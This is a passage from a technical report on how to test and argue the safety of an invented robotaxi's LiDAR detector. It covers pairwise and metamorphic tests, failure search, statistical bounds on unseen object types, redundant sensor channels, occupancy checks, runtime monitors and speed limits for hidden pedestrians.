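Pairwise testing is a common compromise. The developer selects tests so that every value of each parameter appears at least once with every value of every other parameter. There are 1,121 such pairs here, and each test covers 15 of them. Since each of the 20 object types has to appear at each of the 12 headings, the developer needs at least 240 tests, or 12 days on the track.

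The method works well for failures that depend on one or two values, but it can miss those that depend on three or more. Suppose the detector misses vans only when they lie on their left side with the roof towards the sensor. That failure depends on object type, tilt and heading together. In a set of 240 tests, each type appears at each heading only once, with one of the eight tilts, so the set has about a one in eight chance of including the failing combination. If the failure also requires a particular degree of occlusion, the chance drops to one in 40. Covering every combination of three values would take at least 1,920 tests, or 96 days on the track.

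The developer should exclude impossible combinations before building the set, because a pair that appears only in an impossible test remains untested. Testing headings at fixed 30-degree steps can also miss a failure that occurs only between 10 and 20 degrees. Choosing a random heading within each 30-degree sector requires no extra tests and makes the team more likely to find such a failure when it repeats the tests.

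A pairwise set also gives harmless and dangerous combinations the same priority. The developer should therefore add to the track programme the combinations from the hazard analysis in which several protections fail together, such as a van on its side with low sun behind it and a metal barrier beside it.

### Metamorphic tests

Someone normally has to label every object in a scene before a tester can say whether the detector was right. Metamorphic testing avoids much of this work by changing the scene in a known way and checking how the output changes. For an inserted object *o* with a known box *b<sub>o</sub>*, Gao and colleagues expect that

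$$D(m + o) \approx D(m) \cup \{b_o\},$$

where *D*(*m*) is the set of boxes that the detector outputs for scene *m*. In words, the detector should find the new object and keep the boxes it had before.

Other useful relations for the robotaxi include:

| Change to the scene | Expected result | Acceptable exception |
|---|---|---|
| Add a distant object | A near object keeps its box | None, if the new object blocks no beams to the near one |
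| Move the van from 40 m to 35 m | A van found at 40 m is still found | Something else now hides the van |
| Remove an object that partly hides the van | A van found before is still found | None |
| Mirror the whole scene | Every box is mirrored too | Small shifts in position |

An object behind a van can change the detector's output for the van, even though the object can't block the LiDAR's view of it. The network combines information from neighbouring parts of the scene, and the software may discard the van's box as a duplicate or to stay within a fixed limit on the number of boxes. If adding a parked car 60 m from the LiDAR makes the box on a van at 30 m disappear, the developer has found a fault in the detector without labelling anything else in the scene.

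The relations need exceptions for changes that make detection harder. Gao and colleagues, for instance, stop counting an object once the inserted cars hide more than 90% of it. They also compare outputs using AP, so that slight shifts in the boxes do not count as failures. For a safety case, the developer should check each relevant object separately, because missing one van barely changes an average.

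Metamorphic tests cannot detect a consistent error. A detector that misses the van both before and after the change satisfies the relation in the first row. The developer can address this by inserting the van at a known position before making any other change.

### Searching for failures

Unlike pairwise tests, which are fixed in advance, a search uses earlier results to choose the next test. MultiTest inserts up to three cars into a scene, tries up to five positions for each, and keeps a position only if it raises the scene's error score. Missed objects make up half the weight of this score, and false detections and badly fitting boxes make up a quarter each. Missed objects and false detections count more when they are close to the vehicle carrying the sensors.

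Gao and colleagues tested this on 200 KITTI scenes, repeating each experiment five times. Inserting cars at random valid positions lowered the AP of four 3-D detectors by an average of 9.0 points, and the guided search lowered it by 22.8. The average number of missed objects rose from 72 to 108. Both methods used the same detectors, starting scenes and collection of car models, so the difference came from how the tool selected its tests.

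The search also produced useful training data. After retraining with 200 of the generated scenes, the five systems scored an average AP of 86 on the other 800, up from 69. But the training and test scenes came from the same tool, so the systems may have adapted to the way it draws inserted cars rather than become better at finding cars in awkward places. A test on real scans would show which happened.

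Other searches change the object or the scenario. SHIFT3D searches for shapes that are hard to detect. In Hodge and colleagues' system, a language model proposes obstacle layouts and a second model critiques them before a simulator runs them. Depending on the results, the first model then proposes similar layouts or new ones. The system groups the results to suggest triggering conditions, which a developer could add directly to the list that ISO 21448 requires. Its scenarios test obstacle avoidance rather than 3-D detection, so a developer would have to connect it to a realistic sensor simulation to find perception failures.

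A search can show that a failure exists, but not how often it will happen. The robotaxi's miss rate for rare configurations is

$$P(\text{miss}) = \sum_c p(c)\, m(c),$$

where *p*(*c*) is the share of encounters that involve configuration *c*, and *m*(*c*) is the probability that the detector misses the object in it. A search looks for configurations with a high *m*(*c*) and usually ignores *p*(*c*). Suppose it runs 500 tests and finds 150 misses. The detector has not failed in 30% of encounters, only in 30% of the tests that the search chose. If the failing configurations make up one in 10,000 of the rare encounters and the detector handles all others, the miss rate is 0.01%, well within the robotaxi's limit of 0.1%. If they make up 5% of these encounters, the miss rate is 5%, or fifty times the limit. The search would produce the same 150 failures in both cases.

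A developer could correct for this by weighting each result if they knew the probability of choosing each test. In an adaptive search, that probability depends on all the earlier results, and few tools calculate it. The developer would also need to know *p*(*c*), which is hard to estimate for objects the fleet has rarely encountered. Random insertion doesn't solve the problem either, because real vans don't overturn at random positions on the road.

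Failures found by search also give a misleading comparison between detectors. Suppose detectors A and B each miss a tenth of all configurations, independently of each other. If a developer tests both detectors on the configurations that A misses, A fails every test and B fails only a tenth, so B looks far better although the two are equally good. The same bias arises when a developer tests a retrained detector only on its predecessor's failures. Those tests can confirm that the old failures are gone, but to find out whether the new detector is better overall, the developer needs a separate test set chosen before seeing either detector's results.

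## Estimating what the tests have not covered

Planned tests can't include configurations that nobody has thought of, and searching for failures doesn't show how common those failures are. To estimate the risk, the developer needs encounters that nobody selected. The invented robotaxi must miss no more than one object in a thousand encounters with rare configurations, and the most direct evidence would be a long run of such encounters without a miss.

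### Testing without a failure

Suppose the detector misses the object in a share *p* of encounters, independently each time. The probability that it gets through *n* encounters without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, a detector exactly at the limit should have at most a 5% chance (α = 0.05) of passing, so

$$(1-p)^n \le \alpha \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{-\ln\alpha}{p}.$$

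With *p* = 10⁻³ this gives 2,995 encounters, or about 3,000. At one encounter every 10,000 hours, collecting them takes 30 million hours of driving, or six years for a fleet that drives five million hours a year.

An annex to ISO 21448 has an example of the same calculation for driving distance. It divides −ln α by the highest acceptable rate of harm, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains. For the robotaxi's 10⁻⁷ hazardous misses per hour, this again gives 30 million hours.

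The 95% means that a detector worse than the limit would pass at most one such test in twenty, not that this detector has a 95% probability of meeting the limit. A detector that misses only half as often as allowed still has just a 22% chance of passing. If a miss occurs, the developer can't keep driving until the average looks better, because that raises the chance of passing a bad detector. A test that allows one miss has to be planned that way from the start and needs about 4,740 encounters.

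The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The encounters are independent. Twenty robotaxis that pass the same overturned van provide little more evidence than one.
- The miss probability stays constant, so nobody retrains the detector during the test.
- The encounters are a random sample of those the robotaxi will meet in service.
- Somebody notices every miss.

The second assumption is hard to satisfy for six years, because a developer who finds a failure will want to fix it. Strictly speaking, each fix resets the count to zero.

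The developer can save driving time by taking the encounter rate from logs and staging some of the encounters on a track. Both the rate and the miss probability then have sampling errors. Betschinske and colleagues quote a rule from the standard that two estimates at 97.5% confidence together give at least 95%. If the logs contain 1,000 rare encounters in 10 million hours, the upper limit on the rate is 6% above the measured value, and the developer needs about 3,900 encounters without a miss. At 20 approaches a day, a track team could stage them in 196 days. But the staged encounters would count only if the mix of objects on the track matched the mix on the street, which the developer doesn't know.

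Another shortcut is to count a milder event that happens more often. Betschinske and colleagues discuss this for emergency braking, where false predictions of a collision are more frequent than false braking. The robotaxi's developer could count first detections closer than 30 m. If one in 20 of these were also closer than 23 m, the limit on first detections inside 30 m would be 2%, and about 150 encounters without one would be enough. The developer would still have to establish the one-in-20 ratio. More seriously, a detector that never recognises a certain shape may do well on every other object, so there may be no late detections to reveal the problem.

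Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce road testing and found that all had substantial shortcomings and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

### The probability of meeting something new

A random sample of encounters includes unfamiliar types in their natural proportion, so the 3,000-encounter test covers them too. Planned tests contain only known types, so when the evidence comes from them, the developer needs a separate estimate of the missing mass, which is the probability that the next rare encounter is of a type not yet seen in any data or test.

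The usual method comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who developed it during their wartime work on the Enigma cipher. It takes the number of types seen exactly once, *N*₁, and divides it by the number of encounters:

$$\hat M = \frac{N_1}{n}.$$

To see why this works, remove one encounter from the log and ask whether its type appears among the rest. The answer is no only if that type was seen once. Repeating this for every encounter gives the share that would have been new, given all the others. In symbols, if type *c* makes up a share *p<sub>c</sub>* of encounters, the expected missing mass and the expected estimate are

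$$\sum_c p_c(1-p_c)^n \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_c p_c(1-p_c)^{n-1}.$$

They differ by a single factor of (1 − *p<sub>c</sub>*), so the estimate is slightly too high on average, by at most 1/*n*.

Suppose the invented fleet has logged 1,000 rare encounters in 10 million hours, and 30 types occur exactly once. Then about 3% of future rare encounters will be of unseen types. These use up the whole risk budget if the detector misses more than

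$$\frac{10^{-3}}{0.03} \approx 3.3\%$$

of them, even if it never misses a known type.

Because the types describe the street rather than the detector, the developer can combine logs from different software versions. Non-autonomous vehicles can also do much of the data collection for rare events, as Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) note in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*. The developer should count each incident only once. If 20 vehicles record the same unusual object and the log treats them as separate encounters, a type seen once is counted 20 times, which wrongly lowers the estimated missing mass.

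To show that the detector misses at most 3.3% of unseen types, the developer could check how it handled each new type the first time it appeared, provided the type was absent from the training data. About 90 first appearances without a miss would support the claim at 95% confidence. If 3% of encounters involve new types, collecting 90 takes about 3,000 encounters, as many as the original test required. The developer could reach 90 sooner by including older first appearances, but these tend to involve more common types, which may be easier to detect.

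### How far the estimate could be wrong

With only 30 types behind it, the 3% is uncertain. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, studied how to find dangerous contingencies in a power grid and give a bound that holds for any distribution of types. With probability at least 1 − δ, the missing mass *M* satisfies

$$M \le \frac{N_1}{n} + (1+\sqrt2)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}.$$

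For 1,000 encounters and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.16, so the upper limit is 19% and the detector must miss no more than 0.5% of unseen types. Reducing the second term to 0.01 would take about 255,000 encounters, or 2.6 billion hours.

A guarantee that holds for every possible distribution is bound to be loose. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the estimator's expected squared error is at most about 0.62/*n*, even for the worst distribution. For 1,000 encounters, that is a root-mean-square error of at most about 2.5 percentage points, so the true figure is probably much closer to 3% than to 19%. A safety case could use the 3% estimate for planning, but it would need a confidence limit to claim that the requirement is met.

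Maurer (2022), in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*, offers a limit that works better for small values. Let *T* be the share of the last *k* encounters whose type was new when it appeared. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$M \le 2T + \frac{4(e-2)\ln(1/\delta)}{k}.$$

If 20 of the robotaxi's last 500 encounters included something new, *T* is 4% and the upper limit is just under 10%, so the allowed miss rate on unseen types is about 1%. The developer has to fix *k* before looking at the data, because otherwise they might be tempted to choose a stretch with few new encounters.

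The bound that Bubeck and colleagues prove also applies to a chosen subset of types, so the developer can count only those that the detector misses. If it misses two of the 30 types seen once, the estimated probability of meeting an undiscovered type that it misses is 2/1,000, or twice the robotaxi's allowance. This method needs no separate assumption about the miss rate on unseen types, but the margin is still 16 percentage points.

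### What counts as a type

All these figures depend on how finely the developer divides encounters into types, as does ISO's division into known and unknown scenarios. The following invented counts describe the same 1,000 encounters.

| Definition of a type | Types seen once | Estimated missing mass | Miss rate allowed on unseen types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object class | 5 | 0.5% | 20% |
| Class and pose | 30 | 3% | 3.3% |
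| Class, pose, heading and occlusion | 400 | 40% | 0.25% |
| Every measurable detail | 1,000 | 100% | 0.1% |

In the last row every encounter is unique, and the allowed miss rate equals the robotaxi's original requirement. If a developer instead put every overturned vehicle into one type, the missing mass would fall to almost nothing. After one successful detection of a van on its right side, a van on its left side, with its roof towards the sensor, would also count as "seen", even if the detector missed it every time.

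A type should therefore be narrow enough that the detector behaves the same way throughout it. The developer can check this with types that occur several times. If the detector finds some members of a type and persistently misses others, the definition is too broad. The developer also has to define the types before counting them, since a team under pressure could otherwise merge types until the number looked acceptable.

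Maurer's version uses the distance between encounters instead of fixed categories. The developer chooses a distance *r*, and the estimate is the share of encounters that have no other encounter within *r*. Reducing *r* never lowers the estimate. This method suits shapes because they vary continuously, but someone still has to decide how many degrees of tilt equal one centimetre of dent.

### The heavy-tail argument

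*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) gives the best-known argument that testing and fixing may never be enough. Koopman compares two imaginary worlds in which a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. In both, the developer drives a billion miles and fixes every problem found.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
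| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Seen in a billion miles | All, about ten times each | 1% of kinds |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | With luck, no more surprises | 1.01 million |

In both worlds, the vehicle starts the test with the same failure rate and encounters about 1,000 surprises during it. In the world with many kinds of surprise, a billion miles of testing improve safety by 1%. Koopman calls this kind of distribution heavy-tailed, because events that are each very rare together account for much of the total probability. In a slide title, he asks whether the real world looks like this.

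The Good–Turing method can help answer this question. In the world with 100 kinds, almost none would have appeared exactly once after a billion miles, so the estimated missing mass would be near zero. In the world with 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind, so the estimate would be 99%. A developer can therefore use its own logs to judge which of these worlds is closer to reality.

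For values in between, the missing mass alone is not enough. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that results on missing mass cover only the total probability of the unseen, not the probability of each unseen event. If the robotaxi's 3% consists of 30 types that each make up one in 1,000 rare encounters, another 1,000 encounters would reduce it to about 1.1%. If it consists of 3,000 types at one in 100,000 each, the same number of encounters would reduce it only to 2.97%. The number of types seen exactly twice can help distinguish these cases. It should be about 15 in the first case and probably zero in the second.

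One reply to Koopman is that detectors generalise to some extent, and the robotaxi can meet its requirement if it finds 97% of unseen types of object. Another is that one fix may cure several kinds of failure. But in the hypothetical world with 100,000 kinds, the distance between surprises would rise only to 1.1 million miles even if every fix also cured nine others. Fixes can also fail. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* cites a March 2026 report about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's vehicles to stop for school buses.

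Koopman, Kane and Black suggest in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) that a developer could respond to near misses and unusual situations before similar ones cause a loss, and argue that the remaining probability of a loss is low enough. They add that this argument must account for surprises that arrive together. For example, a storm might overturn several vans in one evening, before the developer could respond to the first.

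Koopman now asks whether developers can catch enough of these cases that people will accept the rest. He thinks this is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. That timeline is his judgement of the industry rather than a calculation, but the requirement he describes is the right one. A safety case can leave some surprises unlisted if it sets a defensible limit on the harm they could cause.

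*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) argues that ISO 21448 makes the stronger assumption that developers can write a complete enough specification before deployment. Its counterexamples include robotaxis that drove through a construction site into wet concrete and dragged downed power lines along a street. Developers could add both events to a specification once they had happened. The missing mass is a way to estimate how many such additions remain.

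### Coverage of shapes, poses and features

Coverage measures instead show how much of some space the tests have reached. They are quick to compute and always give a percentage, which makes them attractive for a safety case.

Shape coverage is the share of a library's 3-D models that the developer has tested, or the share of possible shapes that lie close to a tested one. The percentage depends on the library, so a team that tests every car in a collection without boats reaches 100% without testing whether the detector finds a boat that has fallen off its trailer. A more useful figure would be the share of objects in the fleet's logs whose shape is within, say, 10 cm of a tested one, because the fleet encountered those objects on the road.

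Pose coverage counts tested orientations. For heading alone, 12 evenly spaced tests put every possible heading within 15 degrees of a tested one. For all three axes, the share of orientations within an angle θ of a given one is

$$\frac{\theta - \sin\theta}{\pi},$$

with θ in radians. At 15 degrees this is about 0.095%, so the developer needs more than 1,000 orientations per object. At 5 degrees, the number rises from 36 headings to more than 28,000 orientations. Most of them hardly ever occur, because a crashed van usually comes to rest on its wheels, side or roof. Weighting poses by how often they occur saves most of this work but brings back the problem of estimating the frequency of rare events.

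Feature coverage measures how widely the tests exercise the detector's internal features. The simplest form, often called neuron coverage, counts the network's units that respond above some threshold in at least one test. Ordinary traffic may activate nearly every unit in at least one test, while an overturned van activates a combination that no test has produced. Other measures divide each unit's response range into intervals and count how many the tests reach, or calculate how far a test object's features are from those of the nearest training example. Retraining changes the features, so the developer has to recompute these measures for each version.

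The evidence that such measures predict missed objects is weak. In the CrashD tests, the distance from a familiar shape predicted poorly fitting boxes but not complete misses. MultiTest's guided search caused more misses than random insertion from the same collection of car models, so a measure of shape alone would not have predicted the extra misses.

Koopman's slides contain similar examples from camera images, such as a detector missing a person beside a light pole. People and poles are both common in training data, so a measure that counted them separately would have marked both as covered. The slides also reproduce pairs of nearly identical images where a network recognised a bus in only one image of each pair.

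Closeness to the training data therefore doesn't prove that the detector will find an object. In feature space, closeness may even be the reason for a miss. If the detector has never learned to distinguish the flat roof of an overturned van from a wall, it will compute nearly the same features for both. The van will then lie very close to thousands of training examples of walls, which the detector correctly learned to ignore.

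Maurer identifies another problem with distances in high-dimensional spaces. When examples are scattered over a sphere in such a space, any two are almost at right angles as seen from the centre, so they are about 1.4 radii apart. If "close" means within 1.2 radii, even a large sample leaves nearly the whole sphere uncovered. But adding one example at the centre, which is within one radius of everything, reduces the uncovered share to zero. Real features are rarely this extreme, but a coverage figure is poor evidence if one more example or a slightly different threshold for "close" can change it completely.

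A developer can test whether a measure of distance from the training data is useful by sorting recorded encounters by that distance and comparing miss rates. Suppose the detector misses 1% of the nearest half and 5% of the farthest half. The team could then use the measure to choose what to test or label next. These results would not show that the nearest half is safe, because 1% is still ten times the robotaxi's limit.

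Passing every test in a large set has the same weakness. Koopman and colleagues cite the "pesticide paradox" from software testing, in which repairing a system until it passes a set of tests removes only the faults those tests can find. Slightly different faults may survive, however high the coverage.

### Starting from a partial belief

The zero-failure formula does not use what the developer knew before the test. Bayesian inference includes that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible miss rates, and updates it with the test results to give the probability that the detector meets the requirement. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) stresses that this probability differs radically from classical confidence, although people base decisions on both in much the same way.

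Hardly anyone can justify a complete prior. An engineer may have grounds to be 80% confident that the miss rate is below 10⁻⁴ but not know how to distribute the other 20%. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only such partial beliefs. It uses whichever prior consistent with them gives the least favourable result, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains.

Suppose the developer believes with probability θ that the miss rate is at most ε, and wants to show that it is at most *p*, a larger value. The worst prior places all the favourable probability at ε and the rest just above *p*, where a detector fails the requirement but is most likely to survive the test. After *n* encounters without a miss, the probability that the requirement is met is at least

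$$C = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

For *p* = 10⁻³ and ε = 10⁻⁴, the robotaxi needs the following numbers of encounters to reach 95%:

| Prior belief that the miss rate is at most 10⁻⁴ | Encounters without a miss | Driving hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 | 33 million |
| 80% | 1,730 | 17 million |
| 90% | 830 | 8 million |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that the method can make test lengths feasible if confidence is already fairly high. A developer with only a 50% belief would do slightly better with the classical formula. The developer also has to believe that the detector beats the requirement by a clear margin. If ε equals *p*, the worst prior puts its two groups of detectors at almost the same value, and no amount of testing can tell them apart.

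The 80% is hard to justify. Track tests and simulations provide evidence about known configurations, but the belief must also cover unseen ones. If the developer derives the 80% from the same encounters that later count as the test, the safety case uses that evidence twice.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities that software will run without failure in future, instead of bounding its failure rate. For the robotaxi, an 80% belief and 3,000 encounters without a miss would give at least a 94% chance that the next 500 encounters, about a year's worth, also pass without one. This is easier for a reviewer to interpret than a confidence limit, and it can be checked against the fleet's record within a year.

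### Evidence from other conditions and incomplete logs

Evidence collected in one season or city may not apply in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle that has driven through a winter without failure and continues in summer with the same software. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so an assessor is 90% confident that the failure probability is no higher in summer than in winter. The assessor is also 80% confident, for each season, that the failure probability per scenario is at most 10⁻⁴. In the paper's calculation, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can then replace about 120 summer ones.

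The idea is a sensible alternative to counting old evidence in full or discarding it, but the published figures look too optimistic. With 200 summer scenarios and no winter evidence, the paper gives a worst-case confidence of 0.844 that the summer failure probability is at most 10⁻³. The formula for *C* above gives 0.827, and the worst-case prior behind that figure can also satisfy the 90% condition if the assessor assigns suitable failure probabilities to winter. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios raises the paper's figure to about 0.899, but a prior that meets all the stated conditions yields 0.847. The paper omits its proof, so a developer should recalculate the numbers before using them. It also leaves retraining to future work.

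Logs may also lack the detail that the calculation needs. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In their invented log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervenes unnecessarily twice and misses two dangers. A coarser log would record only the total of four failures. The paper finds that claims based on such a log can be dangerously optimistic, even if the assessor makes cautious assumptions about the missing detail. The robotaxi's logs should therefore record missed objects, late boxes and false boxes separately.

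Even a detailed log may not show whether the detector would have failed. If a safety driver brakes when the van is 30 m away, nobody learns whether the detector would have found it by 23 m. Salako and Muhammad note that an assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, and that the answer depends on the model used. For the van, this means simulating the LiDAR data between 30 m and 23 m, which raises the usual doubts about simulated sensors. Leaving such encounters out would be worse, because safety drivers tend to brake when the vehicle seems not to have detected something.

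## Design measures, operating limits and monitoring after release

The invented robotaxi's detector will still miss some objects after all the training and testing. Suppose it misses the object in 10% of its encounters with rare configurations. The requirement allows 0.1%, so other measures have to make up for 99 of every 100 misses. The usual measures suit different failures:

| Measure | Van on its side, in full view | Pedestrian partly hidden by a lorry | Child fully hidden by a lorry |
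|---|---|---|---|
| Second sensing channel | Helps if it fails for other reasons | Helps less, as the lorry often blocks both | No help |
| Check for filled space | Helps | Helps if enough points rise above the road | Marks the space as unseen |
| Monitor for unfamiliar input | Helps if the van looks unfamiliar to the network | Helps if the detector is visibly unsure | No help |
| Driving as if someone may be hidden | Little help | Helps | Helps |
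| Lower speed | Gives more time and a softer impact | The same | The same |

### Two channels and their shared causes

Suppose the robotaxi has a LiDAR detector and a camera detector, and each misses 1% of objects. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same object in 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of encounters. But some causes affect both. If a share β of each channel's misses comes from causes that defeat both at once, and the rest are independent, then

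$$P(\text{both miss}) = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2.$$

For *p* = 1% and β = 0.5, this gives 0.5%, fifty times the figure for independent channels. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, so fixing weaknesses unique to one channel would barely change the result. To reach the robotaxi's 0.1%, the developer would have to show that shared causes account for no more than about 9% of each channel's misses.

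Redundancy also saves little testing. To show with 95% confidence that the camera misses at most a tenth of the objects the LiDAR misses, the developer needs 29 LiDAR misses, with the camera detecting the object in every one. Collecting 29 LiDAR misses by random sampling takes about 2,900 encounters, compared with about 3,000 to test the whole system directly. A targeted search would find LiDAR misses faster, but it would show how well the camera performs only on the kinds of miss that the search tends to find.

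In the nuScenes counts by Cao and colleagues, the camera detector found 46% of all objects but only 22% of those that the LiDAR detector had missed. The counts cover single frames and include many distant objects, so they are a poor estimate of β for a van 40 m ahead, but they are good evidence against assuming that β is zero.

Weather is one shared cause of failure, as Zendel and colleagues found with spray and fog. Other shared causes are easier to overlook. Both detectors may have learned from the same recordings, with the same few overturned vans. They may also pass their boxes to one tracker, which can discard a correct box from either. Radar works on a different principle and copes better with fog, but many automotive radar functions ignore stationary echoes because signs, kerbs and manhole covers produce so many of them. These functions may therefore miss a stationary overturned van.

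The rule for combining the channels matters as much as the channels themselves:

| | Misses if independent | Misses if half share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi brakes if either channel reports an object | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Robotaxi brakes only if both report it | 1.99% | 1.5% |

Requiring both channels to detect an object before braking misses more objects than a single detector would. Developers are tempted to use this rule because braking when either channel detects an object combines the false alarms of both. If each channel causes false braking once in 1,000 hours, the robotaxi brakes falsely about twice in 1,000 hours. A safety case that relies on a second channel should therefore include the rule for combining the channels and the resulting rate of false braking.

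The same reasoning applies to more than two layers. If a second check catches 95% of the objects that the detector misses, and a third measure deals with 80% of what remains, the miss rate falls from 10% to 10% × 5% × 20%, or 0.1%. The developer has to measure the 95% on objects the detector missed, and the 80% on objects that both the detector and the second check missed. Figures from ordinary traffic would probably be much higher, but they wouldn't be relevant.

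### Asking only whether space is filled

An occupancy check doesn't try to recognise anything. It divides the space around the vehicle into cells and asks of each whether something fills it. A laser beam that passes through a cell is evidence that the cell is empty, and an echo from inside it is evidence that it is filled. After each measurement *z*, the software updates the odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{filled} \mid z)}{P(\text{empty} \mid z)} = \frac{P(\text{filled})}{P(\text{empty})} \times \frac{P(z \mid \text{filled})}{P(z \mid \text{empty})}.$$

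Suppose the odds that a cell is filled start at 1 to 100, and an echo is four times as likely if the cell is filled as if it is empty. Six echoes raise the odds to about 41 to 1. At 40 m, the van on its side returns about 250 echoes per sweep, spread over ten cells half a metre wide, or about 25 per cell. The calculation does not use the van's pose or class, so the check is a good complement to a learned detector, which is weak here mainly because its training data contains hardly any vans in that position.

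The CrashD results indirectly support occupancy checks, because most of PointPillars' failures there were loose boxes, and an occupancy check doesn't have to estimate a car's full extent. However, CrashD did not test occupancy checks, and all its cars stood on their wheels.

The check fails mainly on low objects, because the software has to estimate the road's height to remove echoes from the road. At 40 m, an error of one degree in the estimated slope shifts that height by 0.7 m. A person lying across the lane is about 0.3 m high and returns perhaps a dozen points in a single row, so the software could easily discard all of them as road. Sloping streets therefore weaken the check for one of the most important unusual poses.

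People on the ground may also be too close to the vehicle for a roof-mounted sensor to see. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes an e-scooter rider who hit a stopped Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell directly beside it. The robotaxi then started to move. A developer who relies on occupancy needs sensors that cover the area right beside the vehicle, and a rule for what the vehicle does when someone disappears into a part of that area the sensors don't cover.

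The opposite error comes from things that return echoes but are harmless, such as steam, spray, exhaust or a plastic bag. The formula treats echoes as independent, but 25 echoes from one cloud of steam are not. Software can filter out such echoes, but a filter for smoke may also remove the faint echoes from a person standing in the smoke.

Some occupancy systems are neural networks that estimate the filled space from camera images or sparse points. They can fill gaps that the geometric version leaves open. But if they were trained on the same recordings as the detector, they may also learn to treat the van's flat roof as a wall beside the road. The geometric version is therefore easier to defend as an independent check, even if its benchmark score is lower. Both versions share the LiDAR with the main detector, so neither helps if the sensor receives no echo.

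A well-designed occupancy grid marks each cell as occupied, empty or unknown. Cells that no beam from the robotaxi has reached, such as those behind a lorry, are unknown. Software that treats them as empty discards the only information available about a hidden child, which is that one could be there.

### Monitors that flag unreliable perception

A runtime monitor checks the detector while the vehicle drives and signals the vehicle to respond more cautiously when the output seems unreliable. Some monitors compare the detector's current features with those of the training data and raise an alarm when the distance is large. Others measure the disagreement between several versions of the detector, or check whether bounding boxes appear and vanish from frame to frame.

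A monitor can also use conflict between sensors. Patel and Jung (2025), in *Uncertainty Representation in a SOTIF-Related Use Case with Dempster-Shafer Theory*, use a form of reasoning in which each source divides its support between the possible answers and "don't know". Suppose the LiDAR channel assigns 0.7 to "object" and 0.3 to "don't know", and the camera channel assigns 0.6 to "no object" and 0.4 to "don't know". The direct conflict between them is 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. The rule that Patel and Jung chose, which comes from Yager, adds this conflict to "don't know":

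| | Support |
|---|---|
| Object | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 |
| No object | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 |
| Don't know | 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.42 = 0.54 |

The probability of an object then lies anywhere between 0.28 and 0.82. An ordinary average would hide the disagreement in a single middling score, whereas the wide interval can be used to make the planner slow down. But if both channels report an empty road with high confidence, they don't conflict, so the monitor raises no warning. Patel and Jung took their input values from simulation of one scenario, a vehicle overtaking a cyclist in rain and fog, so their work explains a method but provides little evidence that it helps on the road.

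Many detectors attach an uncertainty estimate to each box, so an object that gets no box has no estimate. Only a monitor that covers the whole scene, or the space that another channel reports as occupied, can respond to a complete miss. Monitors based on feature distance also raise no alert if the network's features for the van's roof resemble those for a wall.

False alarms limit how strongly the vehicle can respond. The robotaxi processes 36,000 frames an hour, so a monitor that wrongly flags one frame in 1,000 would raise 36 false alarms an hour. If the detector misses 10% of objects in rare configurations, a real miss occurs once in 100,000 hours. Even a monitor that raised one false alarm an hour would raise 100,000 for every real miss. A robotaxi that stopped at every alarm would be useless and would risk rear-end collisions.

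A mild response is more practical. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when the van becomes visible at 40 m, and the robotaxi slows to 30 km/h. It then has about 3 seconds, instead of 1.2, before it must brake for the van, and the detector gets about 30 frames instead of 12. If the detector still misses the van, the robotaxi hits it with 36% of the energy it would have had at its original speed. The developer should test the monitor together with its response, because a correct alarm at 20 m may still come too late.

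### Driving as if someone may be hidden

For a person whom no sensor has reached, the safety case has to rely on how the vehicle drives. The classic rule is to be able to stop within the distance that the driver can see to be clear. If that distance is *d*, the delay before braking is *t* and the deceleration is *a*, then *vt* + *v*²/2*a* must not exceed *d*, and the highest permissible speed is

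$$v = -at + \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2ad}.$$

With the robotaxi's delay and braking, a vehicle with a clear view of 5 m can travel at up to 19 km/h and still stop within that distance. The limit would be 28 km/h with a clear view of 8.9 m, the distance at which the hidden car reappeared on Cui and colleagues' track.

The rule works for a stationary object beyond a bend or a crest. It is too weak for someone who steps out from the side, because the lane ahead looks clear until the person is in it. Suppose the robotaxi passes a lorry with a sideways gap *g*, and a person emerges in front of the lorry at speed *u*. The person reaches the robotaxi's path after *g*/*u* seconds. If the robotaxi is so close that its front passes within this time, it cannot hit the person head-on, although the person may run into its side. At any greater distance it has to be able to stop, so its stopping distance must be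 no more than *vg*/*u*. This gives

$$v \le 2a\left(\frac{g}{u} - t\right).$$

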